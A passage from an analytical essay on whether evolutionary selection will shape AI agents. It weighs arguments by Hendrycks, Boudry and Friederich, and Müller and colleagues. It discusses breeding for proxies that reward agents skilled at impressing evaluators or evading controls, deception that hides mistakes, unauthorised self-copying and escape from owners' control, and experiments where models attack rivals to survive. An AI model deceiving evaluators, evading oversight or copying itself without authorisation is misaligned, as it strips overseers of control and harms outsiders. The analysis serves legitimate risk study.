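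Evolution also produces cooperation, but Hendrycks doubts that people would benefit from it. Animals return favours when they may need help again, but a far more capable AI would need little from us. Animals also help their kin, but an AI's closest kin are other AIs.

This argument explains how owners could end up running agents that few of them like. It gives weaker support to the claim that selfish agents would win, because that depends on what the people who copy the agents reward. Hendrycks treats deliberate breeding as a kind of natural selection, because the distinction between the two has little theoretical importance in biology. His critics think this distinction is the most important consideration for AI.

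### From blind to deliberate selection

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but consider them too weak to predict which traits will spread. They use a framework from a 2009 book by Godfrey-Smith, who argued that populations can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. In the clearest cases of natural selection, variation is plentiful, copying is accurate, and small changes in an organism usually make small changes in its fitness, so a population can improve step by step. Most computer viruses are marginal cases because they copy themselves but do not mutate.

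Boudry and Friederich place AI development far from the clearest cases:

| Feature | Clearest cases of natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Probably designers, at least in part |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rivals' products and open models |
| Selection | Blind | By people who want particular traits |

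They put most weight on the last row. Even if all the variation were random, intelligent selectors could decide what spreads.

Domesticated animals show how much it matters who controls reproduction. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. Breeders have often killed dogs that attacked people, or prevented them from reproducing. Dogs vary, inherit their temperament and leave different numbers of puppies, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds have become obedient. Other breeders have bred dogs to fight. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". AI weapons would also be domesticated if an army bred them to be as lethal as possible and controlled every copy.

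A domesticated population that regains control over its own reproduction goes feral. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems copying themselves and competing without supervision would pose a grave danger. But they deny that competition between companies for customers is the same thing.

Their main evidence is the history of other risky technologies. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers value safety, regulators demand it and accidents are expensive. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, though critics once predicted that competition would erode its safety standards.

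These examples support a narrower conclusion than Boudry and Friederich draw. A plane crash is public, and passengers know which airline to avoid. If an AI agent saves its user money by harming somebody else, or if the harm takes years to appear, customers have much less reason to choose a safer agent. Safety would then depend mostly on regulation or liability.

Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other ways in which AI differs from aviation and nuclear power. AI can fail in many more ways, so regulators cannot concentrate on a few known faults. Engineers also understand much less of what happens inside it. Boudry and Friederich respond to the second point that breeders managed for thousands of years without knowing about DNA, though some of the potato varieties they bred turned out to be poisonous.

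Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI that understands what its breeders want and pretends to have it. They reply that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the pretence cannot explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to produce it, each generation would have to become slightly more selfish and deceptive than the last, and the designers would have to have never managed to select against the trend. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

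### Breeding intelligence

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels made a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They call selection by a breeder the "breeder" scenario and uncontrolled selection in an open environment the "ecosystem" scenario. Tierra is one of their ecosystem examples.

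They agree with Boudry and Friederich that breeding is less dangerous, but they find the comparison with livestock too reassuring. Farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which did not help the animals escape. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, "closing the very gap that enables human control". An agent that plans better may also be better at getting round restrictions.

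An AI could cause trouble without being more intelligent than people. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence.

Boudry and Friederich expect borrowing to weaken natural selection, but Müller and colleagues also see a danger in it. Bacteria can become resistant to an antibiotic by taking up genes that evolved in unrelated bacteria. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Müller and colleagues argue that a language model could similarly predict which abilities it needs to replicate, then find code that provides them. Borrowing blurs the lines of descent, as Boudry and Friederich say, but it could also spread a dangerous ability much faster than inheritance alone.

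Boudry answered in an essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and the journal published a condensed version as a commentary in July 2026. He pointed out that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for cognitive ability, and that the programs now easily beat grandmasters but are no harder to control. In his view, a drive to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

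Chess programs are a weak comparison, because playing better chess gives a program no new influence over its owner. Companies want general-purpose agents that can write software, persuade customers and find security flaws, all of which could help an agent evade control. Boudry is right that having an ability doesn't give an agent a reason to use it against its owner. But an owner who relies on an agent having no such motive needs a way to check that it has none, and this could be harder with a more capable agent.

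### Breeding for a proxy

Breeders select on what they can measure, which may differ from what they want. A simple model shows how this can produce an unwanted trait even when the owner fully controls reproduction.

Suppose an owner scores a large number of agents and builds the next generation from the high scorers. Each score S is the sum of the agent's real capability C and its skill at impressing the evaluators, D:

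**S = C + D**

C and D vary independently, both follow a bell curve, and successors inherit both in full. C has a variance of 4 and D has a variance of 1, so the score has a variance of 5 and a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24.

If the owner breeds from roughly the top 38% of agents, the average score rises by one standard deviation. Each component contributes to the rise in proportion to its share of the variance:

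- Capability rises by 2.24 × 4/5 ≈ 1.79.
- Skill at impressing evaluators rises by 2.24 × 1/5 ≈ 0.45.

The owner gets mostly what it wanted, along with agents that are better at making their work look good. In the Price equation, both changes belong to the selection term, and the transmission term is zero because inheritance is perfect. No agent had to be selfish or know what the owner was selecting for, so Boudry and Friederich's reply about pretence doesn't cover this case. Skill at impressing people is still very different from a drive for power, though.

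The results get worse when the agents differ less in capability. If every company has copied the best methods, the variance of C might fall to 0.25 while the variance of D stays at 1. Raising the average score by one standard deviation, now about 1.12, would then raise capability by only 0.22 and skill at impressing evaluators by 0.89, so four fifths of the apparent progress would not be a gain in capability.

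Müller and colleagues' concern about cognitive ability applies even if the score has no error. Let D now stand for skill at evading controls, with the original variances, and suppose more capable agents tend to be better at it, so C and D have a covariance of 1. An owner that measures capability perfectly and selects only for it can raise it by one standard deviation, or 2 points. Skill at evading controls then rises by 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 points. Livestock breeders had an easier task because the traits they wanted had little to do with escaping.

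An owner who could measure D accurately could penalize agents for it. In the original example, selecting equally strongly on C − D would raise capability by 1.79 and lower skill at impressing evaluators by 0.45. As in Harris's result on deception, the outcome depends on what evaluators reward. But the problem exists because evaluators can't reliably tell which agents are merely impressing them.

Newer models do better on tests of alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches what people want), and Boudry takes this as evidence that breeding is working. He adds that AI companies retrain models that behave deceptively. Both facts support his view, but alignment tests are also proxies, and companies can retrain a model only for the deception they notice.

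### Many breeders

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download, change and run them. Müller and colleagues argue that such an environment resembles an ecosystem more than a farm, because users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. A company might select for obedience, but a social media platform might then select modified versions that hold people's attention, and criminals might select versions that get past filters.

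Boudry replied that selection by many people still counts as breeding. The crops and dog breeds of medieval Europe came from the decisions of thousands of people with no central plan, and many of them did not realise that they were changing a breed. He thinks variety among breeders even makes it less likely that one type of AI will take over, because people will breed AIs for different purposes, as they did with dogs. If a criminal breeds an AI for fraud, the harm comes from the criminal's aims, much as the harm from cigarettes comes partly from companies that designed them to be addictive.

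Somebody has to decide to run each copy of a downloaded model, and that person's wishes affect what spreads, which answers the claim that open models are already evolving blindly. The argument that breeders will produce variety is less convincing, since it assumes that they want different things. Advertisers, game companies and chatbot makers may sell very different products, but they all profit when people find it hard to stop using those products, so selection could favour the same trait in every branch.

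Whether anyone can end a lineage also matters. A kennel can stop breeding a dangerous line, and a company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. Once thousands of people have copies of a model's weights, they would all have to stop using the model to end its lineage. Their choices can still influence how the population changes, but no single owner can end it.

### What tests of behaviour miss

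In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) expect AI systems to become so complex that evaluators can judge them only by their behaviour, which means tests could miss rare but catastrophic failures.

Suppose an agent fails dangerously once in every 100,000 tasks. An owner who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure. The agent therefore passes almost as often as one that never fails, so selection barely favors the safer agent. The owner would have to test it on about 300,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the agent passes and its copies carry out 10 million tasks a day, they will fail dangerously about 100 times a day.

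In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answered that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs by behaviour and appearance without knowing anything about their genes. He accepts that this is somewhat risky. But copying makes the comparison less reassuring, because a badly bred dog endangers only the people near it, while a million copies of an agent may share the same flaw and meet the conditions that trigger it on the same day.

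Müller and colleagues say that deception can give AI systems leverage over people whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry says that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate people who do, and that their future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception succeeds. He is probably right that imitation explains some of this behaviour, but his claim about future spread is too strong. If a model gets a better evaluation by hiding a mistake, and the company builds on the models with the best evaluations, the deception affects which models the company runs next.

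Müller and colleagues' last argument is that, as a precaution, governments should act on the worst outcome in the range of expert opinion, because experts disagree about how dangerous evolving AI would be and some think it could destroy human society. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over a risk of blood clots, although COVID-19 caused far more clots. He acknowledges that the case for caution is stronger when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible.

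In practice, their positions are closer than this exchange suggests. Müller and colleagues want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. Boudry thinks we are further from danger, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and expects some will eventually get loose anyway.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

An owner who controls every copy of a model can still find it hard to withdraw. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Many people had grown attached to GPT-4o, which tended to please and agree with its users. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one user who wrote that the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

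OpenAI changed its mind within days. By August 12, GPT-4o was again available to all paying users, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. In *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called the failure to keep GPT-4o available for the time being "a miss" and said he had not expected people to be so attached to it.

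On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, and it did. OpenAI said it had earlier brought the model back because some paying users wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Since OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers, that figure may understate how many people wanted to keep it. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface.

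Users' attachment gave GPT-4o about six more months in ChatGPT. In Boudry's terms, the users acted as breeders. The case also resembles Hendrycks's example of an agent that survives because its owner finds it inconvenient to remove. GPT-4o need not have wanted to survive, and OpenAI remained in control throughout, choosing to restore the model and later setting a date to retire it.

A trait that keeps one model running for six months has little lasting influence unless later models have it too. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) reports that OpenAI said improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had made it practical to retire the older models. If those improvements included the manner that users missed, the trait lasted longer than the model because designers copied what people liked.

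### When owners' control weakens

OpenAI could retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT because it ran every copy there. A developer gives up this power when it publishes a model's weights. It can stop supporting the model, but it cannot recall other people's copies or prevent those people from removing the model's safeguards.

Owners' control would weaken further if agents could pay for their own computing power. Suppose each copy of an agent costs $10 a day to run and earns $11, all of which goes towards running copies. The number of copies would grow by 10% a day and double in just over a week. If each copy earned only $9, the number would shrink unless somebody subsidised them. Customers would still influence which agents spread, since they pay for the work, but agents could buy computing power just as easily with money from fraud. The companies that rent out computers could refuse to serve such agents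 if they could recognise them.

The agents in the Hugging Face incident escaped from a test, but they were not feral because they still depended on OpenAI to run them. To be feral, they would have needed a model and computers that OpenAI could not switch off. Müller and colleagues cite evaluations in which AI systems have copied themselves without authorisation. They warn that, once such copies are loose, imperfect attempts at removal would favour the copies that are best at evading it.

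Boudry and Friederich point out that selection would not necessarily be blind if human control ended, because very intelligent AIs might plan their own evolution more carefully than people ever planned theirs. That would work for a single AI without rivals, but if several lineages planned separately, selection could still favour those that planned for their own spread, as in the earlier example of the restrained and spreading lineages.

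Owners can also lose control of the overall result while keeping full control of their own systems. Suppose two companies each have half the market. At one, 10% of agents cut corners, and at the other 50% do, so the average is 30%. Both owners dislike this and reduce their own figure by 5 points, to 5% and 45%. Meanwhile, customers move to the company with more corner-cutting because it is cheaper. The result depends on how many move:

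| Market share of the cheaper company | Effect of breeding within companies | Effect of customers moving | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 0 | 25% |
| 60% | −5 | +4 | 29% |
| 70% | −5 | +8 | 33% |

In the last row, corner-cutting becomes more common even though every owner has selected against it. This is the most defensible form of Hendrycks's argument, and it doesn't require blind selection inside any company. The strict company may also relax its standards to win customers back, which would raise average corner-cutting further.

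Boudry and Friederich's examples show how to reverse the effect. If regulators fined the cheaper company until its price advantage disappeared, customers would have no reason to move, and breeding within the companies would bring the average down to 25%. Such fines work only if regulators can detect corner-cutting and apply the same rules to everyone who might undercut the rest. In a race between armed forces, no regulator has authority over both sides, so the two sides would need an agreement of the kind discussed in the previous section.

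### Thresholds for losing control

The line between breeding and uncontrolled selection is of little use to a regulator who cannot tell when a system has crossed it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that developers assess five properties of an AI system together with the tools and services around it:

- whether it can copy itself or start new instances without a person's decision;
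- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist from one version to the next;
- how new variants arise, for example through rewriting, further training or merging;
- what makes some variants spread more than others, such as test scores, sales or success at evading removal;
- what it can reach, including web browsers, cloud computers and robots.

Most of these properties are harmless by themselves. A chatbot may have a memory and compete for users, but it cannot start another chatbot. An agent like OpenClaw that could copy itself might have all five properties.

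Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep records of each system's descent, covering its prompts, memories, tools and model merges. These records would help with the GPT-4o question by showing which later models had inherited a trait. Rana and Singh would also permit an agent's release only under fixed rules. Agents could not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, every variant would carry a signature that its developer could revoke, and developers would test before release whether they could shut the system down in unfamiliar conditions.

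Most of these rules can be checked with a yes or no, and Rana and Singh do not set a numerical limit. Epidemiologists use a measure that would suit the purpose, the average number of new infections each infected person causes. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below 1. For agents, the equivalent is the average number of unauthorised copies each one starts before somebody shuts it down. Starting with 1,000 loose agents, ten rounds of copying leave about 107 if the number is 0.8 and about 6,200 if it is 1.2.

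The average number of copies each loose agent makes also affects how much evolution can happen. At 0.8, a single loose agent's lineage averages only five agents, including itself, which leaves few chances for a better variant to appear. At 0.99 the average is 100, so a regulator who waits until the number reaches 1 will act too late.

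## Speed: whether selection still favours the fastest copiers

In Spiegelman's test tubes, the strands that copied fastest took over and lost everything that slowed copying down. The equivalent for AI agents would be a population that gives up every aim except its own spread. Some writers expect competition to produce such a population, while others think agents with foresight would avoid it. Both sides accept that a small selective advantage can have a large effect if it lasts.

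### How small advantages compound

Biologists describe how one type replaces another with the replicator equation. With xₙ for a type's share, fₙ for its fitness and f̄ for the average fitness, as in the Price equation, its share in the next generation is

**xₙ(next) = xₙ × fₙ / f̄**

If growth is continuous, the equation becomes dxₙ/dt = xₙ(fₙ − f̄), with fitness now measured as a growth rate. A type gains share when its fitness is above average and loses share when its fitness is below average, even if its numbers are still rising.

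With only two types, A and B, the ratio of B to A changes by a factor of f_B/f_A in each generation. Suppose B is 1% fitter and starts as 1 agent in 1,000, so there are 999 A's for every B. B makes up half the population after n generations, where

1.01ⁿ = 999, so n = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694.

An observer would notice little for most of this time, because B takes 232 generations to reach 1% of the population and 473 to reach 10%. The time in years depends on the length of a generation. The table compares agents made of text files that produce a new version every ten minutes with large models that take six months per version.

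| B's advantage | Generations from 0.1% to half | At ten minutes each | At six months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6,910 | 48 days | 3,455 years |
| 1% | 694 | 5 days | 347 years |
| 10% | 72 | 12 hours | 36 years |

The equation leaves out chance, which matters while B is rare. If the number of copies each agent leaves varies randomly around its average, a single new B with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a line that lasts. The calculation also assumes that B keeps its advantage for the whole period, which is 347 years for large models. No company has kept a small lead in model quality for that long, so only big advantages matter for large models.

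### Computing power as the scarce resource

An RNA strand that took half as long to copy could leave far more descendants by the next transfer. An AI agent, however, takes fewer resources to copy than to run. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2 terabytes, which a connection of 100 gigabits per second can move in under three minutes. Running the copy requires enough chips to hold all the weights in memory. At 192 gigabytes per chip, the weights alone need eleven chips for as long as the agent runs.

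Suppose one lineage can double every minute and another every hour, and each can pay for 1,000 running agents. Starting from a single agent, the fast lineage reaches its limit in ten minutes and the slow one in ten hours. After that, both lineages are the same size and faster copying no longer gives an advantage.

Copying speed still matters when some computers are unclaimed. If both lineages can break into the same 2,000 idle machines, the fast one will occupy all of them before the slow one has finished its first copy. Computer worms compete this way, and so would an agent that spread by breaking into computers.

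*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) compares several ways a language model could reproduce. Copying the weight file takes very few resources but produces no variation for selection to act on. Training each offspring anew produces variation but requires a training run per generation. In one experiment, a tiny model wrote out a 1,791-byte program that trained its successor. Over three generations, 43 of 60 offspring programs were exact copies, and every error in the other 17 was fatal. For a real language model with 0.6 billion parameters, teaching a successor took billions of tokens and days of processor time. Hintze considers this kind of reproduction infeasible for large models for now, and expects that the computing power they need would make it easy to detect them spreading in secret.

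An AI lineage's fitness is therefore mostly its success in obtaining computing power. The lesson from the test-tube experiments should be restated as selection removing whatever uses resources without helping to obtain them. Agents can obtain resources by copying quickly, but also by doing good work, advertising persuasively or pleasing the owner who decides which agents run.

### A market that charged for thinking

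*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested the restated lesson with populations of twenty agents. All the agents ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units and tokens were free. In another, each token an agent wrote cost 1 unit and wrong answers were free. When an agent went bankrupt, the experimenters replaced it with a new one whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents. In a third, neutral condition, they removed two random agents each round and copied prompts from randomly chosen agents.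 They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Final share of the leading founder's descendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 47% |
| Tokens cost money | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 93% |
| No selection | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 32% |

In the market that charged for tokens, working out the answer cost money and won nothing, so the population stopped doing it. By the end, prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". The agents did not plan this, since neither they nor the model that reworded the prompts was given the prices or the agents' results.

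Most agents in this market lost money throughout. At the starting average of 309 tokens, an agent lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in its fifth round. At the final average of 160 tokens, an agent lost 60 units a round and lasted until its seventeenth. Selection favoured the agents that lost money more slowly. Copying speed played no part, because the experimenters filled every vacancy immediately.

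Under the replicator equation, a founder's line would need a constant advantage of about 26% per step to grow from 1 agent in 20 to 93% of the population in 24 steps. This rough estimate of the strength of selection is probably too high, because Pilgrim and colleagues identified the leading line only after each run, and in the neutral condition luck alone took the leading line to 32%.

The neutral populations also drifted towards longer, more accurate answers, but the change was not statistically significant. If the drift was real, selection in the token market overcame a transmission term that acted in the opposite direction.

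The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and its customers paid for wrong answers. Few real customers would keep buying arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. The result applies best to work that buyers cannot or don't bother to check, where agents gain nothing from the extra effort of being accurate.

### Growing first and spending later

An agent that understands this kind of selection can respond in a way that no RNA strand could. If its goals cost resources and win none, it can postpone them. In the early 2010s, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, who both write about the long-term future, argued that this would protect many goals from competition. The argument has three steps:

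1. Whatever an agent wants for the distant future, it can usually get more of it with more resources.
2. Agents with very different long-term goals therefore have the same reason to grow as fast as possible now.
3. If they all grow equally fast, their goals make no difference to their fitness, so each goal keeps its share of the resources until the agents begin to spend.

A lineage can save a lot by postponing spending on its goals. If it spends 1% of its resources on them in each of 100 rounds, it ends up with 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of what a rival that spends nothing has. A lineage that postpones this spending until after the last round has as much as the rival at that point.

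The lineage that waits to spend on its goals also gets more of what it wants. Suppose two lineages start with 1 unit each and resources grow by 10% a round. If one spends 1% of its resources on its goals every round, after 100 rounds it has spent about 620 units and has about 5,040 left. The other, which has spent nothing, has about 13,780 units to spend on its goals.

Shulman's example is a race between two civilisations to colonise distant galaxies with self-copying probes. One civilisation wants to fill the galaxies with happy people, while the other only wants to spread. The first civilisation's probes must carry an extra instruction about what to do at the end, but it is tiny compared with the engines, fuel and navigation data that any probe needs, so it might slow the probes by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light years, they would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

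Christiano added that selection among agents who plan ahead would favour patience, much as patient investors tend to end up with most of the wealth. He was optimistic about a future run by people who care about the long term. *Should we expect the future to be good* divides his case into three premises, disputes all of them and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. It also replaces his "altruists" and "egoists" with "longtermists" and "shorttermists", because the first premise would be much less plausible with the original terms. This correction is important because patient agents need not be kind, and one that wants to cover every planet with statues of itself in a million years has as much reason to wait as one that wants to end suffering.

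### When waiting works

The argument holds only if agents are patient. If resources grow by 10% a round, an agent gains by waiting only if it values a unit spent next round at more than 1/1.1, or about 91%, of a unit spent now. Some goals, such as treating people who are ill today, also have a deadline.

Other goals cannot be postponed because they are rules about how to behave. An agent that refuses to defraud its customers is at a disadvantage in every round in which fraud would be profitable. If it commits fraud for 100 rounds and then becomes honest, it has still broken the rule. Foresight therefore protects goals about the final state of the world much better than it protects limits on how agents get there. This matters for safety because much of what people want from AI agents, such as honesty and obeying the law, is a limit on how they act.

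Saving resources helps an agent only if it can keep them. An agent with a 1% chance of losing everything in each round has a 37% chance of still having its resources after 100 rounds. If those resources grow by 10% per round, waiting one more round is worth the risk on average, but not if the chance of loss rises to 10%. Today's agents own nothing, and their owners can delete them at any time. An agent that expects to be deleted has little reason to wait, unless it trusts another agent to carry out its goals later.

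Every lineage must also be able to use the fastest strategy. If one finds a way to grow 10% faster and keeps it secret for ten rounds, it becomes 2.6 times as large relative to its rivals, and it keeps that lead after they catch up in speed. Goals can also rule out strategies. Agents that don't care about people might take the land and electricity that people need, which agents that do care won't do. But the uncaring agents could be at a disadvantage if customers and trading partners refuse to deal with agents whose goals alarm them.

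The race has to end at some point, as it does in Shulman's example, where the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies forever out of reach. In an endless race, even a one-in-a-trillion difference in speed would eventually decide the outcome, and an agent that always gained by waiting another round would never spend anything. Competition might continue even after every resource is claimed, since lineages could fight over what they hold. The first to stop arming would be at risk, so the lineages might need to agree to limit growth before any of them could safely start spending.

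Finally, the goals have to last until the wait is over. If each redesign has a 0.5% chance of losing the original goal, only about 61% of lines still have it after 100 redesigns. Checksums don't prevent this, because they guard against copying errors, not deliberate changes. Selection doesn't remove the lines that have lost the goal either, because a line that has come to want growth for its own sake behaves exactly like the others while they are all growing. When the others begin to spend their resources on their goals, it keeps growing and gains share.

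*On Evolved Values*, an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, predicts that with enough selection our descendants, whether biological or artificial, will directly value having more descendants. But while every lineage is growing as fast as it can, selection does not favour those that value descendants for their own sake over those that value them only as a means to something else. Hanson's prediction therefore requires some other difference that makes the second kind grow more slowly. For example, working out each time that growth serves a distant goal might take effort or sometimes go wrong. Some lineages might also start using resources for that goal while others are still putting everything into growth.

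### Wages near the cost of hardware

In *The Age of Em*, his best-known account of competition among copies, Hanson (2016) imagines an economy run by "ems", his word for whole brain emulations. An employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Like Shulman, Hanson expects people to keep copying ems as long as it is profitable, until pay has fallen almost to the cost of the computer an em runs on.

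He told Gizmodo that the wage for a job falls to the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive ems to compete for that kind of job. With many copies, the training cost per em becomes very small. If training costs $1 million, it adds $10,000 per em when there are 100 copies, but only $1 when there are a million.

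Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. He compares this with the lives of most people before the industrial era and of almost all animals ever. The ems might work 12 hours a day, as they experience time. Copies that end after a task would do most of the work, which would cut costs by a factor of two or three. He does not think ems need be miserable, since they wouldn't have to suffer hunger, pain or sickness and would spend their leisure in comfortable virtual worlds.

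Faster minds would have no general advantage in the economy of brain emulations, or ems, that Hanson describes. The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so one that thinks 1,000 times as fast costs about 1,000 times as much and does no more work per dollar. Hanson expects managers and programmers to run fast because speed is more valuable in their jobs, while others run more slowly.

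A reviewer on Econlib (2016) argues that Hanson underestimates how much selection would change the workers. If employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked sample of people, they would presumably pick humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Most of Hanson's detailed predictions, which assume that ems behave like ordinary people, would then be roughly the opposite of what would happen. The objection is good because this selection would occur before the copies began to compete with each other. It also suggests that other human traits would fare worse than Hanson expects.

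Low wages also limit the strategy of growing first and spending later. An em that earns barely enough to pay for its computer has nothing to save, however patient it is, but a patient owner of the computers can reinvest the rent. Foresight therefore protects the goals of those who own resources much better than those of ems that only work for them.

Today's AI agents receive no wages, so competition would reduce their owners' profit instead. Suppose an agent earns $11 a day and costs $10 a day to run, and its owner spends another 50 cents a day on checks that prevent harm to outsiders. If competitors push its earnings down to $10.20, the owner loses money unless it drops the checks or someone else pays for them.

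Hanson made his forecast by applying standard economics to a technology that does not exist. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He accepts that strong global coordination to regulate copying could prevent the fall in wages, but thinks it would require strong surveillance, which is hard to manage.

### Language models that gather energy and reproduce

Simulations offer some evidence about what language models do when they can run out of resources or reproduce. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed agents on a 30-by-30 grid. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150, while a food source provided 50. An agent that ran out of energy died. The agents received these rules but no instruction to survive or reproduce.

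With plenty of food, the population of agents in Masumori and Ikegami's experiment grew exponentially over 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after they had the necessary 150 units, but a substantial minority built up much larger reserves first. Selection for speed could probably act on this variation if it were inherited, but all the agents in this run used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no inherited differences between them. Early reproducers therefore could not pass on their tendency to reproduce early, so the run shows population growth but not evolution. The cost of calling the model kept the experimenters from using larger models in this run, and they capped the population in later runs at 60, so computing power was their scarce resource.

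They also put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83.3% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of trials. After the experimenters added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 16.7%.

In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always went for the treasure when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when the path led through lethal poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went for it either way.

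Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models learned from human writing to protect themselves. If so, agents may behave like products of natural selection before any selection has acted on them. But the results varied greatly between models, and one sentence about a game removed most of GPT-4o's attacks. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests each figure comes from very few trials. The models date from 2024 and 2025.

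In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five agents earned energy by answering questions and used it up by thinking. The rewards were 200, 500 or 800 units. Larger models used more energy per token. Writing 1,000 tokens took 30 units for a model with 4 billion parameters and 45 for one with 9 billion. The larger model lost energy on an easy question, which earned 200 units, if it used more than about 4,400 tokens, even when its answer was right.

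When each agent tried to maximise its own energy, the three smallest models stayed active for all 30 rounds in every run. The two larger ones used more energy than they gained, even in a version where every model used the same amount of energy per token. When told to maximise the group's energy instead, some agents gave energy to others that had shut down, and sometimes shut down themselves as a result. The larger models' losses support the restated lesson, since additional thinking was a handicap when it used more energy than it brought in. But all five models were small, and agents could not reproduce, so a successful agent survived without becoming more common.

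*TerraLingua* (2026) adds inheritance. Its agents gather food, age, die and spend energy to reproduce, and their offspring inherit personality traits with mutations. Agents can also leave written notes on the grid. Writing a note may use energy, and notes can outlast their writers. One agent left path markers that others later used to find food. Such a note may help a rival's offspring without benefiting its writer. Selection among agents could make note-writers rarer, but existing notes would still affect who finds food. The simulation produced cooperative norms, a division of labour and attempts at government, so the agents did not devote themselves entirely to reproduction. However, selection could act on little besides the inherited personality traits, because the simulator fixed how those traits mutated and the underlying language models did not change.

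In all these simulations, researchers decided what earned energy. *OpenLife* (2026) instead gave six agents internet access and a means of payment, and made their continued operation depend on a budget. Over about twelve weeks, the project recorded the first income an agent had earned from outside. Six agents are far too few to show selection. But if agents could regularly pay for their own computers, their fitness would depend on what people outside the experiment were willing to pay for.

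## Parasites: whether agents that live off others' work still spread

An agent can also get computing power without earning it, by having other agents do its work or start its copies. Müller and colleagues expect evolving AI systems to do this if nobody controls them. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026), a blog post about their paper, quotes them as saying that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation ..." Simple systems do reliably produce parasites, but for a mechanical reason that may not apply to agents that can refuse a request.

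### Why simple systems produce parasites

Tierra's parasites ran a neighbour's copy procedure. In models of early life, a replicator usually cannot copy itself. It binds to another molecule and copies that one, so its kind multiplies only because many nearby molecules are its relatives. It copies any molecule with the right binding site, including one that has lost the ability to copy others. Such a molecule is a parasite, and it has an advantage because it is shorter.

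Suppose a replicator has 60 instructions, a parasite has 20, and copying takes one step per instruction. The copying machinery can then make three parasites in the time it takes to make one replicator. Parasites make up more and more of the population until too few replicators remain to copy anything, and then both die out.

Hickinbotham and colleagues studied this process in Stringmol, a simulated chemistry whose molecules are short programs. They placed copies of a hand-written, 65-instruction replicator on a grid, where each program could bind only to its neighbours and sometimes decayed at random. Short parasites appeared almost at once. In 12 of 20 runs, the whole population had died out by two million time steps.

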